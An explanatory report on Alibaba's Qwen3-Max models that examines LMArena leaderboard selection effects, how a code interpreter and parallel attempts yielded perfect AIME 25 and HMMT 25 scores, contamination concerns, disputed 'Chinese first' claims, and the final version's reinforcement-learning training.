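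Picking the highest score from several versions of a model can raise the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release, scored 1059 and 1097.

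They also simulated larger numbers of versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the benefit. It reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The company replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. It dismissed the simulation because the researchers had chosen how much the versions' scores varied, which determined the result. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It attributed the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

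LMArena is right about the noise, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from noise. The programmer and writer Willison made a similar complaint about LMArena's first response, in which the company stressed that it published only the released model's score but did not address picking the best of many.

Luck alone could plausibly produce the estimated 11 points. With 3,000 votes, a score has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 12 points too high. Larger gains require versions that differ from each other. LMArena argues that these gains are legitimate because the developer has found the version people like best.

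Singh and colleagues see a problem here too, because a developer often ends up with several versions of similar overall quality that are good at different things. If it picks the one with the highest LMArena score, it gets the version that best suits LMArena's users, which may not be the best for other purposes. Both arguments can be correct, since the winning score may predict future votes accurately and still exaggerate how good the model is at other work.

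Luck of this kind can't explain much of Qwen3-Max-Preview's result. The data on private tests ended in March 2025, so they don't show whether Alibaba tested several versions that summer. If it had tested 50 and gained the full 11 points from the first 3,000 votes, fresh votes would have reduced the gain to about 2 points by October, when the preview had 18,121 votes. A score raised by luck should also have fallen over time, but the preview's rose from about 1430 to 1434.

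Tuning a model to users' taste is harder to rule out, because new votes from similar users don't correct for it. Developers can also learn that taste from the site's data. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May, a developer testing an unreleased model could receive up to 20% of the votes on it. A company that runs its own model, as Alibaba does, also sees every request LMArena sends to the model.

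To measure how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of LMArena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed requests and no human voters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to its leaderboard.

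The preview's results fit this concern. It beat Kimi K2 by 20 points on Arena-Hard v2 and did well on LMArena, but was only average in Vals AI's tests. Alibaba may have tuned it to win votes, or may have put more work into ordinary chat than into tasks such as financial analysis, and either could produce these scores.

LMArena changed some of its practices. In its May policy, it promised to mark a model "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the model received 2,000 votes after its release. On 18 September, ten days after listing the preview, the site introduced a "preliminary" tag for any released model that had first appeared anonymously. It did not accept the researchers' central demand to publish every private score permanently.

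Other critics doubt the voters' judgement. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the user chose an answer that wrongly treated a round 9-inch cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one. Surge AI sells human judgements of AI output, so it has a commercial interest in the question, and Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between users and experts in 2024. But voters may well be worse at judging close contests between strong models, because spotting the better answer can mean checking facts. All of the preview's contests with the other leaders were close.

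### No listing for Qwen3-Max-Thinking

Arena's changelog lists `qwen3-max-preview` on 8 September 2025 and `qwen3-max-2025-09-23` on 30 September. Up to 26 October 2026, it has no entry for the preview or final version of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The next Max model in the log is `qwen3.5-max-preview`, on 19 March 2026.

The log covers only "notable" updates, so it may have left out a brief or minor listing of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But the site added many other reasoning models in this period, including Kimi K2.5's thinking version on 27 January 2026, the day Alibaba opened the API for the final version of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. AITNT's January table includes several Qwen reasoning models but not Qwen3-Max-Thinking, although its preview had been available for two months.

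Without an LMArena listing for the final version, votes there can't show whether users preferred it to the preview. Comparisons of the two versions have to rely on benchmarks, such as those on which Artificial Analysis found a clear improvement.

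## How did Qwen3-Max-Thinking reach full marks on AIME 25 and HMMT 25?

Alibaba got the two perfect scores by giving the unfinished Qwen3-Max-Thinking a code interpreter and letting it make parallel attempts. Researchers understand both methods well, but Alibaba has published so little about its setup that outsiders can't tell how much either one added to the scores.

### The two contests

The Mathematical Association of America runs AIME for students who did very well on its easier AMC contests. Entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every problem can be solved with pre-calculus methods, and calculators are not allowed, according to the Washington Student Math Association's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*. The first of the two 2025 papers took place on 6 February, according to AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME I*.

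HMMT followed nine days later at MIT. Students had one-hour rounds in algebra and number theory, geometry, and combinatorics, plus a team round and a "guts" round (HMMT, 2025). The HMMT 25 test set has 30 problems with short final answers. It leaves out tasks like those in HMMT's *Team Round* (2025), where students had to write proofs, which software can't yet grade reliably.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested language models on both contests. They ran each model four times on every problem, without tools or voting, and compared the averages with the scores of the top 1% of human entrants:

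| | AIME 25 | HMMT 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

GPT-5's averages correspond to 28.5 problems out of 30 on AIME 25 and 26.5 on HMMT 25. A model at that level needs help with only a few problems in each contest to get full marks.

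### What Alibaba reported in September

Alibaba Cloud announced the scores under the heading "Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Heavy)". xAI also uses "Heavy" for a version of its model Grok 4. Alibaba described the method in a single sentence, which mentions a code interpreter and "parallel test-time compute techniques". Alibaba didn't specify which HMMT contest it meant, but it must be the one in February 2025, because The Decoder labels the results in Alibaba's chart HMMT25 and the November round had not yet taken place.

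The chart compared Qwen3-Max-Thinking with Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's top model at the time. It showed Qwen3-Max-Thinking with the two perfect scores and 85.4% on GPQA. The Decoder reported that the model matched the other two models on the mathematics contests.

That may be slightly too generous to xAI's Grok 4. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* gives Grok 4 Heavy 100% on AIME 25, 96.7% on HMMT 25 and 88.4% on GPQA. The chart probably used this version, since ordinary Grok 4 averaged only 90.8% on AIME 25 in tests by Balunovic and colleagues. If so, Qwen3-Max-Thinking solved one more HMMT problem than Grok 4 Heavy and scored three points lower on GPQA. Alibaba didn't say whether its model had the same two aids on GPQA. A code interpreter would probably help less there, because many of the questions depend on knowledge of biology or chemistry.

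In November, Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* reported the two scores without saying that the model had used code or made parallel attempts. It also listed Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 among the rivals, perhaps because Alibaba had compared Qwen3-Max-Instruct with them in the same September post.

### How a code interpreter helps with mathematics

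AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 4* has a good example of a problem that a program can solve. Students had to find how many ordered pairs of integers (x, y), with both numbers between −100 and 100 inclusive, satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

A student would start by factoring the left side into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One of the two factors must then be zero.

- If 3x + 2y = 0, x has to be even. Writing x = 2k gives y = −3k, so k can run from −33 to 33. That makes 67 pairs.
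- If 4x − 3y = 0, x has to be a multiple of 3. Writing x = 3t gives y = 4t, so t can run from −25 to 25. That makes 51 pairs.

The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

A model with a code interpreter can skip all of this and test every pair:

```python
count = 0
for x in range(-100, 101):
    for y in range(-100, 101):
        if 12*x*x - x*y - 6*y*y == 0:
            count += 1
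print(count)
```

A computer checks all 201 × 201 = 40,401 pairs in a fraction of a second, and the program prints 117. The program needs no factoring, and it can't count (0, 0) twice, a mistake that would lead a student to answer 118.

The model still has to translate the problem into code correctly. Python's `range` leaves out its second number, so `range(-100, 101)` stops at 100. If the model writes `range(-100, 100)`, the program misses the pair (75, 100) and prints 116.

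Alibaba Cloud's developer documentation, *Code interpreter* (2025), divides the process into four stages. The model first reasons about the request and plans a solution. It then writes Python code, which Alibaba's software runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Next, the model reasons about the result, and finally it writes the answer. It can use the interpreter more than once before answering. In one example, it calculates 123 to the power of 23, then divides the result by 5 in a second program.

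Alibaba's examples also show the limits of the tool. In one sample response, the interpreter correctly calculates 123 to the power of 21, which has 44 digits, but the model's answer gives the digit count as 43. The model apparently didn't use code to count them. In the division example, the interpreter returns 2.338016430028866e+47, a decimal rounded to 16 significant digits. This rounding matters on HMMT, where an answer may be an exact fraction or contain a square root. The model then has to keep the calculation exact or work out which expression the decimal stands for.

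Many contest problems are too large for a direct search. One problem in HMMT's team round involves placing rooks on a 2025 × 2025 grid. Each of the 4,100,625 cells is either empty or holds one rook, so there are 2 to the power of 4,100,625 arrangements before any other rule applies, far too many for any computer to check. A model can instead search much smaller grids, look for a pattern and extend it to 2025. Students had to prove their answers in the team round, but on AIME 25 and HMMT 25 the model gets full credit for a correct final answer, even if it only guessed the pattern.

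Some problems remain hard even when a model can run code. Balunovic and colleagues let models run code up to 20 times per problem on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems designed for programmers. GPT-5 had the best score, 55%.

### How parallel attempts are combined

A model usually picks each token partly at random. If it answers the same question twice, it can therefore produce two different chains of reasoning and reach two different answers. Parallel sampling takes advantage of this:

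1. The system sends the same problem to the model several times. Each attempt runs separately, with no access to the others, and can use the code interpreter if the developer allows it.
2. The system collects the final answer from each attempt.
3. It combines them into one answer, either by taking the most common one or by having a model judge the solutions.

The benefit of voting is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. With five attempts, the chances are:

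| Right answers out of five | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% |
| 3 | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% |
| 2 | 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 13.2% |
| 1 or 0 | 3.1% |

The right answer always wins if it gets at least three votes. The first three rows add up to 83.7%, so voting raises the success rate from 70% to about 84%. With nine attempts, it would be about 90%.

This assumes that the right answer needs an absolute majority. If two of the five attempts are right and the three wrong ones all differ, the right answer still wins with two votes. The success rate with five attempts is therefore about 97% when wrong answers never agree.

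Voting can also lower accuracy. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the right answer wins a vote of five only about 32% of the time.

The Decoder describes a different way to combine attempts, in which the system generates several solutions and picks the best. Balunovic and colleagues used a version of this on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models had to write full proofs. Two proofs are rarely identical, so the system can't simply choose the most common one. Instead, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them two at a time in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored 38% this way. One of the human graders looked at some of the 32 original proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. The method was also expensive, at about $200 for 24 final answers from GPT-5.

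### Why voting helps less in practice

Attempts by the same model aren't really independent. They come from the same parameters, so a gap in the model's knowledge or a tempting misreading of the problem can affect all of them.

Two imaginary models that both average 70% on 30 problems can benefit differently from voting. The first has a 70% chance of solving each problem, so voting helps it as calculated above. The second always solves the same 21 problems and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other nine. Its five answers to each problem always agree, so its score stays at 70% however many attempts it makes.

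Real models fall somewhere in between. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)* lists results for eight attempts per problem. A verifier, in the fourth column, is a model or program that judges whether a solution looks correct:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote with a verifier | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
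| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

QwQ-32B, an older Qwen reasoning model, got 70% of its attempts right, as in the example. If its attempts had been independent and all the problems equally hard for it, at least one of the eight attempts would have been right on more than 99.99% of problems. In fact, at least one was right on only 25 of the 30 problems (83.3%). All eight attempts failed on the other five, so no method of choosing between them could have produced a correct answer.

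Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3 model, is probably a better guide to Qwen3-Max-Thinking. For every problem, at least one of its eight attempts was right, but majority voting scored only 96.7%. The remaining difficulty was recognising the right answer when most attempts gave a different one. A verifier recovered about half of the marks lost by majority voting.

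A code interpreter can make voting more effective by making the attempts less alike. On the AIME problem above, several attempts might do the algebra by hand and agree on 118 because they all counted (0, 0) twice. An attempt that runs the search program would get 117. The vote could still favor 118 if most attempts used the algebra, but a judge that sees the program's output has a good reason to prefer 117.

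### Why HMMT answers are harder to count

Voting on AIME answers takes very little software because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the system only has to count identical numbers. Careless mistakes can also scatter across those thousand values, although a common wrong answer such as 118 can still get several votes.

HMMT answers can be fractions, lists or expressions with roots, and can often be written correctly in several ways. Suppose three of five attempts find the right answer and write it as √2/2, 1/√2 and 2^(−1/2), while the other two both answer 1. A system that compares the answers as text counts two votes for 1 and one for each of the others, so the wrong answer wins. The system has to recognise that the first three are equal before it counts the votes.

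Balunovic and colleagues ran into the same problem when grading. They wrote a program that converts each answer into a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the official one. A language model compared the two answers separately, and the researchers reviewed the response themselves whenever the two checks gave different results. They did this because each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a single grading error changes the result noticeably.

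### What Alibaba did not disclose

The September post leaves out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the test:

- how many attempts the model made at each problem;
- whether Alibaba combined them by voting, judging or some other method;
- how many tokens each attempt could use, and how often it could run code;
- how many times Alibaba ran each contest;
- what the same checkpoint scored with only one of the two aids, or with neither.

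The cost depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the later public versions, an attempt that uses the full reasoning limit costs about 49 cents at the lowest international price. Eight such attempts would cost about $4 per problem, or $118 for a contest of 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the contest would cost about $940. Most attempts would stop well before the limit, but a perfect score from eight attempts would still be a different achievement from one that took 64.

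The number of runs matters because scores vary between runs. In January, Alibaba Cloud reported that the final version scored 98.0% on HMMT 25. A single run of 30 problems can give 96.7% or 100% but nothing in between, so the 98.0% must be an average of at least five runs. The 100% from September could be an average of many perfect runs or the result of a single run.

Without a score for the unaided checkpoint, it is also impossible to tell how much the two aids contributed. Opper's *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)* lists the closest outside figure, an independent score of 82% on AIME 25 (about 25 problems) for the Thinking preview, but doesn't give the test settings. If this was an average of single attempts without tools, and the September checkpoint was about as good, the aids added around five problems. Both assumptions are uncertain. The 82% is also surprisingly low for a reasoning model,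 since the non-reasoning Qwen3-Max-Preview had already scored 80.6% in Alibaba's own tests.

Alibaba may have used "Heavy" to mean different things in September and January. In January, Alibaba Cloud introduced a heavy mode that works in several rounds and compared it with "standard parallel sampling and aggregation". The September description fits the standard method better, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed that it used that method.

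### What users could call on 3 November

From 3 November, users could run the Thinking preview in Qwen Chat or through the API. ToolNavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking* warned that the perfect scores depended on tools and extra computation, and that the model might score lower on leaderboards with standard settings.

Some developers also had access to the code interpreter. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation of 7 November, they could turn it on with `enable_code_interpreter`, but only for `qwen3-max-preview` in thinking mode, and only through the API in the Beijing region, not Singapore. One of the sample responses is timestamped 31 October, so the tool was probably ready when the preview opened.

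Alibaba didn't charge extra for the interpreter, but using it increased the number of tokens. After each program runs, the model processes the request again, together with its earlier work and the program's result. In the example with 123 to the power of 21, this raised the input from 287 to 734 tokens.

The documentation lists no heavy setting, and nothing in it suggests that one request could start several parallel attempts. Developers could build a simple version themselves by sending the same problem several times and counting how often each answer came up. In the Beijing region, they could do this with the code interpreter on, using both aids that Alibaba had named. They would still have to guess how many attempts to make and how to choose between them.

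## How much do the perfect scores prove, and were they a first for a Chinese model?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking may well have been the first Chinese model with perfect scores on both AIME 25 and HMMT 25, though OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro already had both. The scores are good evidence that the model could solve nearly any problem of this kind when it had a code interpreter and several attempts. They are much weaker evidence of how it compared with other leading models, because several of those had also scored perfectly or come within one problem of doing so.

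### Where the claim came from

In its September post, Alibaba Cloud called the model's reasoning "unprecedented" but did not claim that the perfect scores were a first for a Chinese model. Sharma wrote in *AIME'25 Perfect Score! Qwen's Seven-Model Release Sparks Major Family Update* that a "domestic" model had reportedly scored 100% on both contests for the first time. The article is undated, but Sharma treats Alibaba's September launches as that week's news. The word "domestic" and the links to a video on WeChat suggest that the article drew on a Chinese original.

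The claim that the scores were a first for a Chinese model spread in November, after the Thinking preview opened. The South China Morning Post covered the scores on 4 November. Ground News' *Alibaba’s AI aces top global maths contests, challenging OpenAI’s dominance* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's headline, but neither the headline nor the summary there mentions a Chinese first. 961 Today's *Alibaba*, which cites the newspaper by way of a third outlet, describes the model as the first in China to reach this level. It also calls the two contests "sports competitions", evidently a translation error. The claim could have come from the newspaper or from an outlet that retold its report.

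A report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further and said that a Chinese model had reportedly matched or exceeded Western ones at this kind of reasoning for the first time. That is wrong, at least for AIME 25. In the tests by Balunovic and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B from July 2025 averaged 92.5% without tools, slightly more than Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

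By February 2026, Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, was crediting the final version with the perfect scores and with a first for a Chinese model. Alibaba had published the scores four months before that version existed. *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), more accurately attributed the scores to the "early preview", which its headline calls a half-finished product.

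### Which rivals had similar scores

The most useful comparison comes from Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Moonshot published scores for its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking with no tools, with Python and in a heavy mode, alongside several rivals' scores in the same settings. Most of the rivals' scores come from their own developers, and Moonshot tested the rest. The last row of the table adds Alibaba's September result. All figures are percentages.

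| Model | AIME 25, no tools | AIME 25, Python | AIME 25, heavy | HMMT 25, no tools | HMMT 25, Python | HMMT 25, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5 | 99.1 | 100 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 (heavy: GPT-5 Pro) | 94.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4 (heavy: Grok 4 Heavy) | 91.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 100 | – | 74.6 | 88.8 | – |
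| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.3 | 58.1 | – | 83.6 | 49.5 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, September | – | – | 100 | – | – | 100 |

The meaning of "heavy" varies between rows. Kimi's heavy mode runs eight attempts at once, then the model reviews them all and writes a final answer. GPT-5 Pro also uses parallel computation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), and Vellum's *GPT-5 Benchmarks* specifies that it scored 100% on AIME 25 with Python. GPT-5 Pro therefore had the same two kinds of help as Qwen3-Max-Thinking. OpenAI launched it on 7 August, nearly seven weeks before Alibaba's announcement.

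Kimi K2 Thinking can't have been the first Chinese model with both perfect scores, because it missed a few points on HMMT 25 even in heavy mode. It also came out after Alibaba's post. Kimi's announcement is undated, but it includes results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, five days after the post. DeepSeek's V3.2 models, including the Speciale variant, also came out after the post. Another Chinese developer, such as ByteDance, could still have reported the same pair of scores earlier. Neither Sharma nor 961 Today compares Alibaba's scores with earlier results from Chinese rivals, so the claim that they were a first is plausible but unproven.

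A perfect score on AIME 25 was no longer unusual by then. Five of the six systems in the table reached 100% with some kind of help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only help was Python. HMMT 25 separates the systems slightly better, since only GPT-5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 100%.

### What the aids were worth to other models

OpenAI warns against directly comparing AIME scores obtained with and without tools. In the table, for example, Python and heavy mode together raised Kimi K2 Thinking's score by 5.5 points on AIME 25 and 8.1 points on HMMT 25, or about 1.7 and 2.4 problems. Python provided most of the gain on both contests.

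Those figures are fairly precise, because Kimi averaged 32 runs for the scores without tools and 16 for those with Python. They are also the best available guide to how much the same aids might have helped Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If it gained about as much as Kimi's model, the September checkpoint would have scored around 94% on AIME 25 and 92% on HMMT 25 without them. That is only a rough guess, and the independent score of 82% for the Thinking preview on AIME 25 would imply a much larger gain.

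How much a model gains from running Python depends heavily on the model. Kimi K2 0905, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length, rose from 51.0% to 75.2% on AIME 25 when it could run Python, and from 38.8% to 70.4% on HMMT 25. DeepSeek V3.2 scored far lower with Python in Kimi's tests than without tools in DeepSeek's own, perhaps because it couldn't combine long reasoning with tool calls in Kimi's setup. A code interpreter doesn't automatically improve a score, and part of Alibaba's achievement was building a model that could use one well.

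### What 60 correct answers can show

The two contests have 60 problems between them, which is a small sample. Suppose a system, meaning the model together with its tools and repeated attempts, solves each problem independently with the same probability p. The probability that it solves all 60 is then p⁶⁰.

| Chance of solving each problem | All 30 right | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.2% |
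| 95% | 21% | 5% |
| 98% | 55% | 30% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |

A system with a true success rate of 95% would get two perfect scores, or 60 out of 60, about once in 20 tries. By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore compatible with any success rate above about 95%. A perfect score on only one contest would be compatible with rates down to about 90%.

Balunovic and colleagues calculate their margins of error differently, as 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. For GPT-5 on AIME 25, with 95% of 120 answers correct, this gives a margin of 3.9 points. The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because it gives a margin of zero however few problems there were, which would wrongly imply that the system could never make a mistake.

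Contest problems vary in difficulty, which makes a perfect score somewhat more impressive for a given average. A system that always solves 29 of the 30 problems and has a 40% chance on the last one would average 98% but get a perfect score only 40% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, the same average would produce a perfect score 55% of the time.

A perfect score is weaker evidence if it was the best of several runs. A system with a 98% chance of solving each problem has about a 91% chance of at least one perfect paper in three runs. Publishing only the best result from several checkpoints has a similar effect, as with private test versions on LMArena. There is no evidence that Alibaba selected its results in this way.

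The order of the leading systems means very little when their scores are this close to the maximum. A system with a true success rate of 98% would get at least 59 of the 60 problems right about two times in three. The one-problem gap between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Grok 4 Heavy could easily disappear or reverse if both companies ran the tests again. GPT-5 without tools scored 88.3% on HMMT 25 in the tests by Balunovic and colleagues and 93.3% in Kimi's table, a difference of one and a half problems.

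The problems separating a 90% score from a perfect one were probably in geometry and combinatorics. Balunovic and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved every algebra problem across four 2025 contests, but only 91% of the combinatorics problems and 81% of the geometry problems. The models rarely found the elegant geometric arguments that students learn, and mostly turned diagrams into coordinates and calculated, which a code interpreter makes easier. HMMT 25 has more geometry and combinatorics problems than AIME 25, so the perfect HMMT score is more impressive.

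Success on one contest also predicts success on similar ones, though imperfectly. Models ranked in much the same order on AIME 25, HMMT 25 and CMIMC, a contest at Carnegie Mellon University, with correlations above 0.8. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 92.5% on AIME 25 and only 71.7% on HMMT 25, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME 25 and only 58.1% on CMIMC.

### Whether the model had seen the problems

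Both contests took place in February 2025, more than seven months before Alibaba announced the scores. By then, the problems and worked solutions were on public websites. If Qwen3-Max's training data included some of them, which researchers call contamination, the scores may partly reflect memorized answers. Alibaba hasn't disclosed when the training data ends or whether it removed contest problems.

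Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human entrants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. A model that performs like a student at a certain percentile in 2025 should match a student at the same percentile in 2024. Many models beat that expected score on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points. The worst case was QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team, which beat it by about 40 points.

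On HMMT, the differences between the two years were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that developers are less likely to have included this contest in their training data because it is less well known. This is another reason to give Alibaba's HMMT score more weight than its AIME score.

Shortly after the first 2025 AIME exam, lemmata (2025) noted in *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* that models performed about as well on it as on the 2024 exam, which eased some of the worry about contamination. The later analysis is more convincing because it covers more models and accounts for the exams' difficulty.

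A new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched for earlier versions of the 2025 problems with OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching AI tool, and found similar ones for eight of the 30 on AIME 25 and one of the 30 on HMMT 25. The first problem on AIME 25 asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when the first divides the second.

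The solution takes only a few lines. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A strong model could solve this problem without having seen it before. Most of the other problems that Balunovic and colleagues found were also fairly easy, and they concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

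Their own tests avoided most contamination because they ran many models within days of each contest. That wasn't possible for a model that Alibaba announced in September, or for GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Kimi K2 Thinking. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust all of these scores as measures of ability on new problems, but it doesn't necessarily make the comparison between them unfair.

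Developers can also contaminate a result without training on the problems. If they repeatedly check a contest score while choosing settings or checkpoints, they gradually fit the model to that contest. AIME 25 was one of the standard tests for reasoning models throughout 2025, and Alibaba had already used it to promote Qwen3-Max-Preview.

A model with web access could look up the answers. MEXC's report criticized Alibaba for offering no evidence of closed-book testing. Alibaba mentioned only a code interpreter, which isn't a search engine, but it didn't say whether programs in the sandbox could reach the internet. Web access can make a large difference. Kimi found that its model scored 51.3% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could visit Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmark datasets. Its official score with tools, for which Kimi blocked the site, was 44.9%.

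### The final version's scores

In January, Alibaba Cloud published new mathematics results for the final version. IMO-AnswerBench, in the last column, is a set of olympiad-level problems with short answers.

| Model | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 99.4 | – | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, final version | 98.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
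| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 78.3 |

Alibaba's January results table has no AIME 25 score, so it doesn't support Digital Applied's claim that the final version scored 100% on that test. The final version could probably match or come very close to the September result with the same aids, but Alibaba didn't publish such a result.

The final version's 98.0% on HMMT 25 and the September checkpoint's 100% were achieved under different conditions. Alibaba gives 83.9% for IMO-AnswerBench in the table and 89.5% with standard parallel sampling, so the table's scores evidently don't include parallel sampling. They probably don't include tools either, because the full table has a separate row for Humanity's Last Exam with tools. If so, the final version did almost as well on HMMT 25 without parallel sampling or a code interpreter as the September checkpoint did with both. That would make the 98.0%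 more impressive than the perfect score, although it got much less attention.

The November score is the best evidence that the model's ability didn't come mainly from memorization. Those problems didn't exist when Alibaba announced the perfect scores, and students saw them only about two months before the final version's snapshot. Alibaba may have added them to the last stages of training, but it had much less time to do so than with the February contest.

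The final version scored 3.3 points lower on the November contest than on the February one, a difference of about one problem in 30. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 4.2 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 2.3. The November problems may have been harder for models, or the February problems may have been in all three companies' training data. Since the other two models' scores fell by similar amounts, the drop is no reason to suspect Alibaba in particular.

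IMO-AnswerBench leaves more room for improvement, and the final version scored 2.4 points behind GPT-5.2-Thinking and slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on it. The HMMT results also suggest a model close to the best American ones. The evidence for this was less clear in September. When HKU Business School tested 37 Chinese and American models released up to that month, the American models dominated in olympiad-level reasoning, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking wasn't yet available to outsiders.

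All these tests check only the final answer. Writing a complete proof was much harder for models in 2025, and GPT-5 scored 38% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), too low for a bronze medal. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese developers Huawei and Xiaohongshu have since both announced full marks on the 2026 IMO, and Xiaohongshu said no language model had done this before under the contest's official judging.

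## What further training did the final Qwen3-Max-Thinking receive?

Alibaba says it used a large amount of reinforcement learning to make the final version, and trained it in two steps to use tools. It hasn't disclosed how much of this training came after the preview or which algorithm it used. The Qwen team's research papers give a good idea of the likely methods, but none describes this model's training.

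### What Alibaba disclosed

ToolNavs reported that when the preview opened in November, the Qwen team described it as an intermediate checkpoint still in training. The final version's snapshot name contains the date 23 January, 81 days after the preview opened. The simplest explanation is that Alibaba kept training the same parameters during that time. Its statements don't rule out that it instead went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there with a better method.

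In January, Alibaba Cloud credited the model's performance to "scaling up model parameters" and "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning". It didn't say how many GPU hours or training steps this took.

Alibaba never said that the model had grown since the preview, though the phrase about parameters sounds that way. Qwen3-Max already had more than a trillion parameters in September, and Alibaba still gave its size as "over 1 trillion" in its news article on the January launch. Alibaba was probably comparing the model with earlier Qwen reasoning models, such as the one with 235 billion parameters. Enlarging a model during post-training would also be unusual, since the new parameters would normally need pre-training.

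Alibaba gave a little more detail about how it trained the model to use tools. It first fine-tuned the model on tool use, then trained it further on "diverse tasks using both rule-based and model-based feedback". As a result, the model automatically selects when to use search, memory or the code interpreter in Qwen Chat, where users previously had to select a tool before each task.

### Rule-based and model-based feedback

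The January post doesn't define the two kinds of feedback, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* uses the same terms for the smaller Qwen3 models.

With rule-based feedback, a program scores the model's answer. If the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 117, the program gives 1 point for 117 and 0 for anything else. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. It can also check whether an answer follows formatting instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

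These scores are easy to compute and hard to cheat, but contain little information. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass or fail doesn't show the model how to correct a failed attempt. Training with such scores still works well. When they used this kind of score to train two small Qwen3 models on programming problems, the models' results on new problems rose by 3.7 and 4.9 points.

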